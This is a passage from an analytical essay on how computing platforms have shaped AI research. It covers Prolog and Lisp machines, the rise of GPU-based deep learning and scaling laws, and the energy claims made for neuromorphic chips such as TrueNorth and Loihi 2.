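Sten-Åke Tärnlund, one of the foreign experts whom ICOT invited to evaluate the project in 1992, put the speed of the final prototypes, the parallel inference machines, at about 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the target range. But he adds in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". ICOT reached its target partly by changing what it counted as an inference, probably because of the change of language, since an inference in KL1 does not have to support backtracking.

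Other governments started their own programs before these results came in. The US Department of Defense began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent $1 billion on it over ten years, more than twice Japan's budget. Britain started the Alvey Programme, and the European Community set up ESPRIT, a fund for research in information technology. American companies formed a joint research corporation, MCC, after legal changes allowed competitors to collaborate on early-stage research. Bull, ICL and Siemens opened a shared laboratory, ECRC, which built its own Prolog machine.

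### What Lisp machines did

Lisp represents almost everything, including programs, as lists. Each link in a list holds two addresses, one for an item and one for the next link. On the PDP-10, the computer many AI laboratories used in the 1970s, both addresses had to fit into one 36-bit word. That left 18 bits for each, so a program could reach only about 262,000 (2^18) memory locations. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes how this limit and slow shared machines led researchers at MIT's AI laboratory to start designing a computer for Lisp in 1974.

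A Lisp variable can hold any kind of value, so the computer has to check the types of two values before adding them. An ordinary chip needs extra instructions for this check, and skipping it risks a wrong answer. Machines from Symbolics, the best-known Lisp machine company, attached a few bits to each word of memory to identify its type. The hardware checked these tags while it did the addition, so the check took no extra time. The machines also had special instructions to help with garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs.

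In *Symbolics Architecture*, Moon (1987), a Symbolics engineer, compares computers with similar cycle times. He reports that a Symbolics 3640 ran a Lisp benchmark 1.75 to 3.9 times as fast as DEC's VAX, depending on which Lisp the VAX used. The VAX was 1.8 times as fast on a Fortran benchmark. The 3640 was also 2.1 times as fast as the Motorola 68020, an ordinary microprocessor, but Moon had scaled the 68020 down from 16 to 10 MHz to match the cycle times. At the 68020's full speed, the 3640 would have been only about 1.3 times as fast, although it was still checking for errors that the 68020 ignored.

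Symbolics had 21 founders, most of them from MIT, and launched its first machine in 1981. Its customers wanted to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many of these customers had money from the US military, which was funding such work for its "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Symbolics's product sales reached $101.6 million in 1986, then fell to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. The company filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

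By the mid-1980s, cheap workstations from Sun and DEC were good enough to run Lisp, and a Symbolics machine cost perhaps five times as much as a DEC. Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics's management. The company designed its own monitors, missed deadlines and did not switch fully to selling software until 1993, although many customers had wanted the software without the hardware.

### Why the machines failed

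Prolog hardware lost its lead in much the same way. Van Roy compares systems on five small programs, taking the speed of DEC-10 Prolog as 1:

| Machine | Prolog system | Clock (MHz) | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Built for Prolog* | | | |
| PSI-II (ICOT, 1986) | ESP | 6.45 | 16 |
| KCM (ECRC, 1989) | KCM-SEPIA | 12.5 | 32 |
| VLSI-BAM (Berkeley, 1991) | Aquarius | 20 | 72 |
| *General-purpose* | | | |
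| Sun 3/60 | Quintus | 20 | 4 |
| DECstation 5000/200 | SICStus | 25 | 10 |
| DECstation 5000/200 | Aquarius | 25 | 71 |
| MIPS R3230 | Parma | 25 | 140 |

The two DECstation rows show the gain from better software. On the same computer, the Aquarius compiler was seven times as fast as SICStus, a popular commercial-quality system. The gap would probably be smaller on large programs, which Aquarius handled less well. Special hardware gave a much smaller gain. Designers measured the benefit of the Prolog features at 1.6 times on the KCM and 1.7 times on the VLSI-BAM.

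A gain of that size doesn't last long. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, estimates that microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, doubling in speed every three years on average. At that rate, an ordinary chip makes up a factor of 1.7 in a little over two years. Moon had already conceded that conventional hardware would always be "a couple of years ahead" because it had a larger market. The special features roughly cancelled that lag, leaving little to justify a higher price.

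ICOT's parallel machines had the same problem. Furukawa's figures imply that each of their processors ran at about 200,000 LIPS. On the list-reversal test, Parma ran at about 3 million LIPS on one ordinary MIPS chip. That test favors Parma, and KL1 inferences differ from Prolog ones, but these differences probably don't explain all of a fifteenfold gap. Van Roy (1995) wrote that rapid progress in compilers and standard hardware had made building Prolog machines less interesting.

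The project's theory of intelligence may also have been wrong. Carl Hewitt, who had developed a rival approach to programming, thought logic was too narrow a foundation even for computing. *Middle History of Logic Programming* (Hewitt, 2009) rejects Kowalski's claim that all computation can be treated as deduction, and its main counterexample is concurrency. If two people try to withdraw the last $100 from a shared account at the same moment, the program and the initial balance do not determine whose request arrives first. ICOT's experience gives Hewitt some support, since the project had to give up part of Prolog's logical search to make parallel programming manageable.

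The more familiar objection is that someone has to write down the facts and rules in a logic program, whereas a neural network learns its own representations from data. The later success of deep learning makes this objection look strong, but the objection doesn't explain why the hardware failed. Lisp machines did not depend on the theory that reasoning is deduction, yet they failed for similar reasons at about the same time. If the theory had been right, customers would probably have run their logic programs on cheap workstations. The project's wider ambitions could then have survived its machines, but for the most part they did not.

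A shortage of applications also hurt the Fifth Generation project. In a report for ICOT's evaluation workshop, Shapiro (1992) judged that the project had met its technical goals and shown that its approach was practical, but not that it was clearly better. Its researchers had built the applications in an artificial setting instead of leaving them to people who needed them, and the software ran only on ICOT's own machines. Hervé Gallaire, who had led ECRC, also saw little real-world use. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he suggested writing an ordinary payroll package to compare its development time and running costs with those of conventional software. More applications might have kept the software in use, but Symbolics had applications and paying customers and still lost its market to cheaper machines.

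### What the project left behind

The evaluators of 1992 were mostly positive. Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. *Report on ICOT* praises the institute for training its researchers well and giving its software away. These opinions deserve some skepticism because many of the evaluators worked on logic programming themselves. Shapiro joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to urge MITI to extend ICOT's life. The evaluators' criticisms are more credible because they had reason to play them down.

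Later historians also see gains from the project. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits it with developing a generation of Japanese researchers and speeding up work on parallel Prolog, most of it done in other countries. SICStus, which came out of that work, is still sold. ESPRIT developed into the European Union's present research framework programmes. In 1993, Van Roy described Prolog as having a stable niche in industry.

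### The three questions

Lisp machines did work that people valued, and for a few years they did it better than anything else on the market, though not more cheaply. Prolog machines were also fast for their time, but few people with practical problems to solve used ICOT's machines.

Only the Fifth Generation project was built around a theory of intelligence, and that theory predated the hardware. Prolog was ten years old when the project began, and it outlived the special machines built for it. Lisp was older still, and Lisp machines were better equipment for work AI researchers were already doing.

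The Fifth Generation project changed how some people measured progress. MITI set a national target in LIPS, and engineers abroad used the same unit. In California, for example, Tick (1983) estimated in *An Overlapped Prolog Processor* that a Prolog processor could reach a peak of 450,000 LIPS. One evaluator in *FGCS Assessment* (1992) valued the project's unity of purpose partly because it gave everyone "a way of measuring progress". The unit made sense under the theory that reasoning is inference, which implies that a machine that makes more inferences per second can do more reasoning.

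This is some evidence for claim (c), that a new platform would lead the field to judge progress differently, but the change was narrow and brief. LIPS measured a machine's speed, and the distant goal was still an intelligent machine. When the parallel machines reached 100 million LIPS, Shapiro and Gallaire wanted to know who was using them. A year later, Van Roy left LIPS out of his performance tables.

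## How graphics processors made deep learning the standard approach

Lisp and Prolog machines had a small technical advantage and a small market, and ordinary computers soon caught up. Graphics processing units (GPUs) had a much larger advantage at training neural networks, and video gamers had already paid for their development. Deep learning went from a minority interest to the standard approach within a few years of 2012, which is the clearest case of a new computing platform changing the direction of AI research.

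### Why neural networks suit GPUs

In a network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. To process 100 images together, the computer has to calculate 100,000 sums, which takes 100 million multiplications. None of these sums depends on the result of another, and they all follow the same instructions, so designers can devote most of a GPU to arithmetic. Prolog programs are very different. In the family example, the program has to find Ann's child before it can look for that child's children.

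Working in batches also eases the memory problem. The chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all 100 images, whereas a chip running a language model for a single user has to fetch every weight again for each token. Training adds a second pass, in which the computer works out how to change each weight. This pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first, and nearly all of it is also matrix multiplication.

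### AlexNet and Google's cat detector

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights. According to their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the Toronto entry missed the right answer on 15.3% of photographs and the runner-up on 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the answers of several networks, but a single one missed about 18% in the team's own tests.

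The AlexNet team split its network between two GPUs because each had just 3 gigabytes of memory. They expected to improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) treats AlexNet as the tipping point for deep learning on GPUs.

A Google experiment from about the same time allows a more direct comparison of hardware. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They wanted to know whether it would learn to detect objects that nobody had pointed out. One of its units came to respond to faces, and the network also picked up cats. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, then repeated the experiment at Stanford with GPUs. (Andrew Ng worked on both.)

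| | Google | Stanford | Stanford, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Best unit's accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

Always answering "no face" would have scored about 65%. The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported hardware costs of around $1 million for Google and $20,000 for Stanford. The lower figure probably refers to the three-machine system, since 64 GPUs alone would have cost more. If these prices are roughly right, GPUs were 50 times cheaper for this job. Hooker estimates that ordinary microprocessors doubled in speed every three years, and at that rate they would have needed about 17 years to close such a gap. The Prolog machines' special features gave them a lead of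 little more than a factor of two.

The Stanford team also changed the network to suit the GPU. In the original design, each unit took input from its own small patch of the image, so most of the entries in the table of weights were zero. The team's first GPU code for this design ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of over a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared a patch, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and more than doubled the speed.

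The larger network had six times as many weights but did slightly worse at detecting faces, people and cats. Coates and colleagues suspected that networks of this size might need new algorithms. AlexNet, which learned from labelled photographs, achieved far more with 60 million weights.

### The hardware lottery

In Hooker's account, an idea wins the hardware lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, which does not show that it is better than its rivals. Good ideas can also lose, as when Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Others rediscovered several of his ideas a century later, when electronics made them practical.

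Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight, by the 1960s, and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the type of network that AlexNet used. Yet the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker largely blames the von Neumann design of the processors of the time, which made them poor at matrix multiplication. A few groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but these required custom silicon and had no consumer market to pay for it. Programming languages probably also helped symbolic AI stay popular, because Lisp and Prolog made symbolic programs easy to write and neural networks awkward.

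While general-purpose chips were improving quickly, almost every research idea ran faster without any effort from its supporters. As those gains slow, chip makers increasingly rely on specialized designs, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are built around matrix multiplication. Ideas that need other operations benefit much less from these designs, so by the same argument, pursuing them becomes more expensive.

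Hooker's example is capsule networks, whose inventors wanted to correct weaknesses in how standard image networks handle rotation and the arrangement of an object's parts. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Designing a chip for capsule networks would typically take two to three years and cost $30–80 million, and a chip maker needs a use that will last more than three years. New chips therefore tend to suit models that have already succeeded.

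Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may simply not be very good. Hardware doesn't fully explain the success of neural networks either, because AlexNet also needed over a million labelled photographs, and ImageNet, which supplied them, only appeared in 2009. This is consistent with Hooker's view that a breakthrough needs several things to go right at once.

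### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws a different conclusion from much the same history. He argues that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but the gains level off, and a simpler method overtakes the system as computation gets cheaper.

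In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later, with search plus learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and then deep learning took over with more computation and even less built-in knowledge. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. On this view, deep learning became the standard approach on its merits, and GPUs only made that happen sooner.

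Sutton treats computation as a single resource that keeps getting cheaper. Hooker argues that a chip can be efficient for one kind of calculation and inefficient for another. Sutton's own chess example involved special hardware. Prolog also fits his argument poorly, because it was a general method based on search and computers ran it faster every year, yet it still lost to other approaches. He could reply that people had to write all its facts and rules by hand.

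Plotting performance against computation for two rival methods can show whether one is better or just happens to suit today's chips. Suppose method B is as good as method A but runs ten times less efficiently on those chips. The two will perform equally well for the same number of arithmetic operations, but B will cost ten times as much to reach the same result, a difference that a better chip could remove. If B is a worse method, it will lag even with the same number of operations, and no chip will fix that. The test is fairer if both methods have been tuned a similar amount, which is rare when one has been neglected.

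The Transformer, the design behind most language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM that did not depend on the speed of the chip. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and so makes poor use of a GPU. When OpenAI researchers compared the two designs with the same number of weights, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but did worse on later ones.

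The history of machine translation gives each side something. For about a decade, systems based on counts of short word sequences improved steadily with more data, until neural networks abruptly overtook them. Saphra and colleagues accept the Bitter Lesson, since scale dominated in both periods, but credit new hardware with making the switch possible. Hardware probably had more influence on when deep learning won than on whether it would. That still leaves room for good ideas that nobody has been able to try at scale. (Critics of AGI as a research goal have extended the metaphor to a "goal lottery", in which goals win through similar luck.)

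### Scaling laws

AlexNet's inventors expected more computing power to improve their results. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) quantified this effect for language models. They measured "loss", which depends on the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model always gives the right token a 5% chance, its loss is −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

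When the budget was divided well between model size and data, loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by

10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89.

A drop in loss from 3.0 to 2.67 is like raising the probability of the right token from 5% to 6.9%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation.

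These returns were poor but very regular, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on loss. A company could therefore get a predictable improvement by spending more, without a new idea.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, they would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that the advice was wrong. They found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase.

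Part of the earlier error came from the training schedule, which changes the weights by large amounts early in training and smaller amounts later. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through, when the changes were still large. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they were. Most of their models were also small, many with under 100 million weights.

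To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues compared a new model, Chinchilla, with DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

Gopher: 6 × 280 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 5.0 × 10²³

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion weights × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.9 × 10²³

Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher but did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found problems with one of the three methods used to derive the rule but still supported increasing model size and training data at similar rates.

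Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed a new formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses about 0.35 for both exponents. With those values, ten times the computation shrinks the part of the loss above E to about 67% of its previous size. If E is 1.7 and the current loss is 2.0, the loss falls to 1.9. The 2020 formula would have given 1.78, though Kaplan and colleagues had warned that its curve would have to flatten.

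### From a curve to a date

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes scaling laws as a way to estimate the return on investment in larger models. Combined with trends in price and spending, scaling laws also give a timetable. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecasting post, the computing power of the largest training systems is growing 160-fold in four years, or about 3.55 times a year. Genewein and colleagues' figures for chips and spending imply a similar rate of 3.75 times a year. Under the 2020 formula, a 160-fold increase in computing power lowers loss by 22%. A forecaster could therefore estimate years in advance roughly what loss a company would reach and what it would cost.

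Forecasting AGI also requires an estimate of how much computation it needs. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Cotra used the brain to estimate the computation needed to train "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms to estimate when someone could afford to train it. Her median estimate was around 2050, and two years later she revised it to about 2040.

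The scaling laws do not supply that threshold, because they relate computation to loss, and no equally reliable formula relates loss to the ability to run a company or prove a theorem. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that error falls with computation as a power law, and an experiment could refute it. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities will emerge as error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when.

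GPT-3 made the strong version persuasive anyway. It was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network, and *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an online essay about it, reports that the gains continued where many people had expected them to stop. That was good evidence that larger models would gain more abilities, but much weaker evidence about how much larger a model would have to be to reach AGI, particularly when people could not agree on what AGI was.

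### Hooker's case against scaling

Hooker again questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and did so more forcefully in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. In the later paper, she argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) adds that Hooker finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

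These examples are weaker than they look, because the number of weights is a poor guide to training computation. BLOOM's developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, or two per weight. Chinchilla had 20. BLOOM's defeat therefore mostly confirms Hoffmann and colleagues' correction. The Falcon example is better. Meta reported training Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion:

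Llama-3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 38 × 10²³

The small Llama 3 won with about a fifth of the computation, so better data and methods can substitute for a lot of hardware. But a company can also use them to train a larger model. Meta's larger Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, beat the small one. Genewein and colleagues treat algorithmic efficiency as one of three factors to multiply together. On that view, Hooker's examples show that one factor grew rapidly, but they don't show that another failed.

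Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. According to Dubach, she argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss from the first stage of training, not performance on the tasks people care about. Later work suggests that even the loss is hard to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that estimates of scaling laws were hard to reproduce and those based on small models were unreliable. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an engineer who trains models agrees that more computation obviously helps at some level, but warns that scaling is not as easy as people think.

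Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that companies usually plot their results on a logarithmic scale, which makes very expensive gains look steady. It also accepts that scaling has clearly worked, since GPT-3 wrote much better text than GPT-2. Both can be true because a small fall in loss may bring a large gain in usefulness, especially near the minimum, as Kaplan and colleagues suggested. Dubach, who follows AI spending as an investor, puts the industry's total bet on scaling at over $1 trillion and thinks Hooker is either early or about to be very publicly wrong. AI has continued to improve quickly since, but that alone does not tell us how much of the improvement came from computation. (Whether GPUs themselves can keep getting better is a separate dispute.)

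### The three questions

GPUs were clearly better and cheaper for work that people valued. The closest comparison suggests that they cost about one-fiftieth as much, and AlexNet won a competition that researchers already cared about.

GPUs brought no new theory of computation or intelligence. Engineers designed them to draw pictures, and the main ideas behind neural networks were already decades old. Scaling laws are the closest thing to a new theory, but they are formulas fitted to data. Kaplan and colleagues compared theirs to the gas laws and hoped that someone would find a deeper theory to explain why the scaling laws hold.

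The platform did change what people counted as progress. Researchers began to report loss against training computation, and companies used the resulting curves to justify larger budgets. Governments adopted training computation as a measure too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These changes are much better evidence for claim (c) than Japan's brief use of logical inferences per second.

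However, the change strengthened the AGI framing, because GPUs and scaling laws gave people a way to estimate what AGI would cost and when it would arrive. The goal itself was older, since Legg and Hutter had published their definition of universal intelligence five years before AlexNet.

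## Brain-inspired chips: how they work and what they have achieved

Neuromorphic chips are designed to save energy by doing less arithmetic, as the brain does. Most of a brain's neurons are silent at any given moment, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers have been building circuits that imitate it since the 1980s. The best of these chips use far less energy than a GPU on certain small tasks. But none has yet changed a field the way GPUs changed image recognition, when their ability to do more arithmetic at once made deep learning practical.

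### How a spiking neuron works

The most common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total V, called its potential, and updates it at every time step:

V(t) = λ × V(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t), summed over every input i.

- sᵢ(t) is 1 if input i sends a spike at step t, and 0 if it does not.
- wᵢ is the weight of the connection from input i.
- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the leak. At 0.9, the potential loses a tenth of its value at each step.

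If V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to and resets V, usually to zero.

Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9, and the neuron has two inputs, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.3.

1. A spikes, so V = 0.6.
2. Neither input spikes, so V leaks to 0.54.
3. B spikes, so V = 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.3 ≈ 0.79.
4. A spikes again, so V = 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.6 ≈ 1.31. The neuron fires and resets.

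If A's second spike had come ten steps later, V would have leaked to about 0.25 by then, and the spike would have raised it only to 0.85. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of spikes as well as their number.

Chips differ in how they update their neurons and what their spikes can carry. IBM's TrueNorth raises or lowers a neuron's stored value by a fixed amount at each step, instead of by a fraction of that value (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016, *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*). Intel's Loihi 2 lets a spike carry a whole number.

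A simple spike is either present or absent, so the neuron adds an input's weight when a spike arrives and never has to multiply the input by the weight. An input with no spikes uses almost no energy. Oliver Rhodes, a neuromorphic researcher interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), describes putting processors to sleep until a spike wakes them, which engineers call event-driven operation.

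The chips also keep their weights beside the neurons that use them. TrueNorth has 4,096 small cores, each with 256 neurons and its own 256-by-256 grid of connections. Because the weights stay in place and only spikes travel between cores, the chip avoids the constant traffic between memory and processor that slows language models on ordinary chips. But this design limits which networks will fit. A TrueNorth neuron can send its spikes to only one core, so if two cores need the same signal, the designer has to use up a second neuron as a copy.

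### When spikes save energy

Consider a layer with a million connections. An ordinary network does one multiply-add (a multiplication followed by an addition) per connection, or a million in all. A spiking version might run for four time steps with 10% of its inputs active at each:

1,000,000 × 10% × 4 = 400,000 synaptic events.

The spiking network saves energy only if an event uses less than 1,000,000 / 400,000 = 2.5 times as much energy as a multiply-add. These numbers are illustrative, but *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) treats the same activity and number of steps as typical.

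An event needs only an addition, which takes less energy than a multiply-add. But many values in an ordinary network are zero too, and a well-designed chip can skip them. If 80% are zero, the ordinary network needs only 200,000 multiply-adds, and an event has to use less than half the energy of a multiply-add to save energy overall.

To process a spike, the chip also has to deliver it and look up the weight before doing the addition. Yan and colleagues estimate, based on Intel's first Loihi chip, that sending one spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An addition takes about 0.05 picojoules, so delivering the spike uses more than 50 times as much energy as the addition.

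To make the comparison fair, the study matched each spiking network with an ordinary one that could express the same values. Over seven steps, a spiking neuron can fire between zero and seven times, so it can express eight values. An ordinary network can send the same information in a single three-bit number. On typical neuromorphic hardware, a spiking network that runs for five steps wins only if fewer than 5.7% of its inputs spike at each step. The limit for three steps is 8.2%, so the network in the example, with 10% activity over four steps, would lose.

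These limits may be too strict. The calculation counts a separate delivery for every connection, but on a real chip one message can serve many neurons in the same core. When Yan and colleagues assumed that most spikes stayed within their own core, the typical spiking network came out ahead, in some cases by about a factor of two.

They also fed the measured activity of real networks into their model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a spiking network with three time steps used 99% as much energy as its ordinary counterpart and classified 82% of the images correctly. With seven steps, it matched its counterpart's accuracy of 93% but used 2.2 times as much energy. *Sustainable AI* (2025) gives another reason why spikes can take a lot of energy. An ordinary chip can load a weight once and use it several times in a row, but spikes arrive in an unpredictable order, which makes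 this reuse impossible.

Processing photographs is a poor use of these chips, though. Spikes suit signals that rarely change, such as video of an empty corridor. If each neuron spikes only when its input has changed since the last frame, the chip does very little computation until someone walks in.

### Why training is hard

To calculate how to change a weight, backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the units between that weight and the output. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero except at the jump, where it is infinite. A zero slope makes the whole product zero, so the weight doesn't change and the network doesn't learn.

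The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The neuron still produces real spikes when the network runs, but the training program pretends that the jump is a gentle slope when it works backwards. Esser and colleagues used

slope = max(0, 1 − |r|),

where r is how far the neuron is above its threshold. A neuron at r = −0.2 does not fire, and its true slope is zero, but the formula gives 0.8. Training can then adjust its weights. At r = −3 the formula gives zero, and training leaves the neuron alone. This is reasonable because a small change could make the first neuron fire but not the second.

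The weights caused a similar problem. Esser and colleagues restricted them to −1, 0 and 1, which rules out small changes. Their program therefore kept a precise hidden copy of each weight, made small changes to that copy, and rounded it whenever the network ran.

Researchers did all the training on GPUs and then loaded the finished network onto the TrueNorth chip. Another method is to train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one. Yan and colleagues found that this conversion caused almost no loss of accuracy. Either way, the neuromorphic chip runs a network that was trained on a GPU. Brains seem to learn without backpropagation, adjusting each connection with signals available nearby, but engineers have not yet made such local rules work as well as backpropagation on large problems.

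### From the silicon retina to TrueNorth

The field began with Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech. At very low voltages, the current through a transistor depends exponentially on the voltage, much as the current through a nerve cell's membrane does. Mead used this resemblance to build analog circuits that behaved like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. The best known was a silicon retina that he made with Misha Mahowald, which had 2,500 neurons (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic computing at scale*). It led to event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of taking complete pictures.

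Later designers mostly switched to digital circuits, which are easier to manufacture and program. In 2008 IBM and its university partners began work on TrueNorth under SyNAPSE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. The programme aimed for a processor with a million neurons, which IBM achieved in 2014. The chip had 256 million connections and used about 70 milliwatts. On a video of 400 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second, it used 63 milliwatts, according to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014), or about 2 millijoules per frame.

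Esser and colleagues also tested TrueNorth on eight standard image and sound datasets. It processed 1,200 to 2,600 frames a second using 25 to 275 milliwatts, with accuracy close to the best of the time. These figures are impressive, but they do not show how much energy a GPU would have needed for the same work.

The more dramatic comparisons used a strange baseline, the power an ordinary computer needs to simulate a brain. Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, wrote in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) that a supercomputer would need 12 gigawatts to run a real-time simulation with as many connections as a human brain, which uses 20 watts. This shows that ordinary computers are bad at simulating brains, but we can infer little from it about how much energy they need to recognize a face, which does not require simulating a brain.

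Modha hoped to fit 4,096 TrueNorth chips in a rack and compared the moment to the unveiling of ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. But TrueNorth never became a common platform, and the hardware guide *TrueNorth* now lists it as "End Of Life". IBM's later NorthPole chip keeps memory close to the processing but is not built around neurons.

### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel introduced Loihi 2 as a research chip with up to a million neurons. In *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023), Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues, who work for Intel, report some of the most useful measurements in the field, because they name the rival hardware and describe how they set it up.

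The first test used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from dashboard video. Loihi 2 used 0.09 millijoules per frame, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for devices, used 13.7 millijoules, about 150 times as much. The comparison was fair in that the GPU ran Nvidia's own optimizing software with 8-bit numbers. But the network had only 351,000 weights, which left much of the GPU idle. Processing 16 frames together cut the GPU's energy use to 5.3 millijoules per frame but made each result take longer.

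The 150-fold figure also depends on the video already being stored on the Loihi chip. When the data came from outside the chip, a software bottleneck raised Loihi's energy use to 1.26 millijoules, which cut its advantage to 11-fold, or 4-fold when the GPU processed frames in batches. Each frame also took 65 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 on the GPU working one frame at a time. Loihi's squared error was 40% higher in either case. A real car would have to get its video from outside the chip, so the smaller advantage is more realistic for now, although better software could remove much of the bottleneck.

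In a second test, removing noise from speech, Loihi 2 used 74 times less energy than the same GPU board and produced slightly cleaner sound. The baseline was weaker in this test because the GPU ran a different network, from Microsoft, which had five times as many weights and used 32-bit numbers. Intel's network needed nearly ten times less computation, so much of the energy saving came from the network. In addition, about 96% of the GPU board's energy went to keeping it switched on. That matters in a hearing aid, but it doesn't show that GPUs are inefficient when busy.

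Hala Point, the largest Loihi system, fits 1,152 Loihi chips into a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel (2024) reports that it has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel delivered the system to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The company claims the system performs 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional deep networks, an efficiency it says rivals or exceeds that of GPUs.

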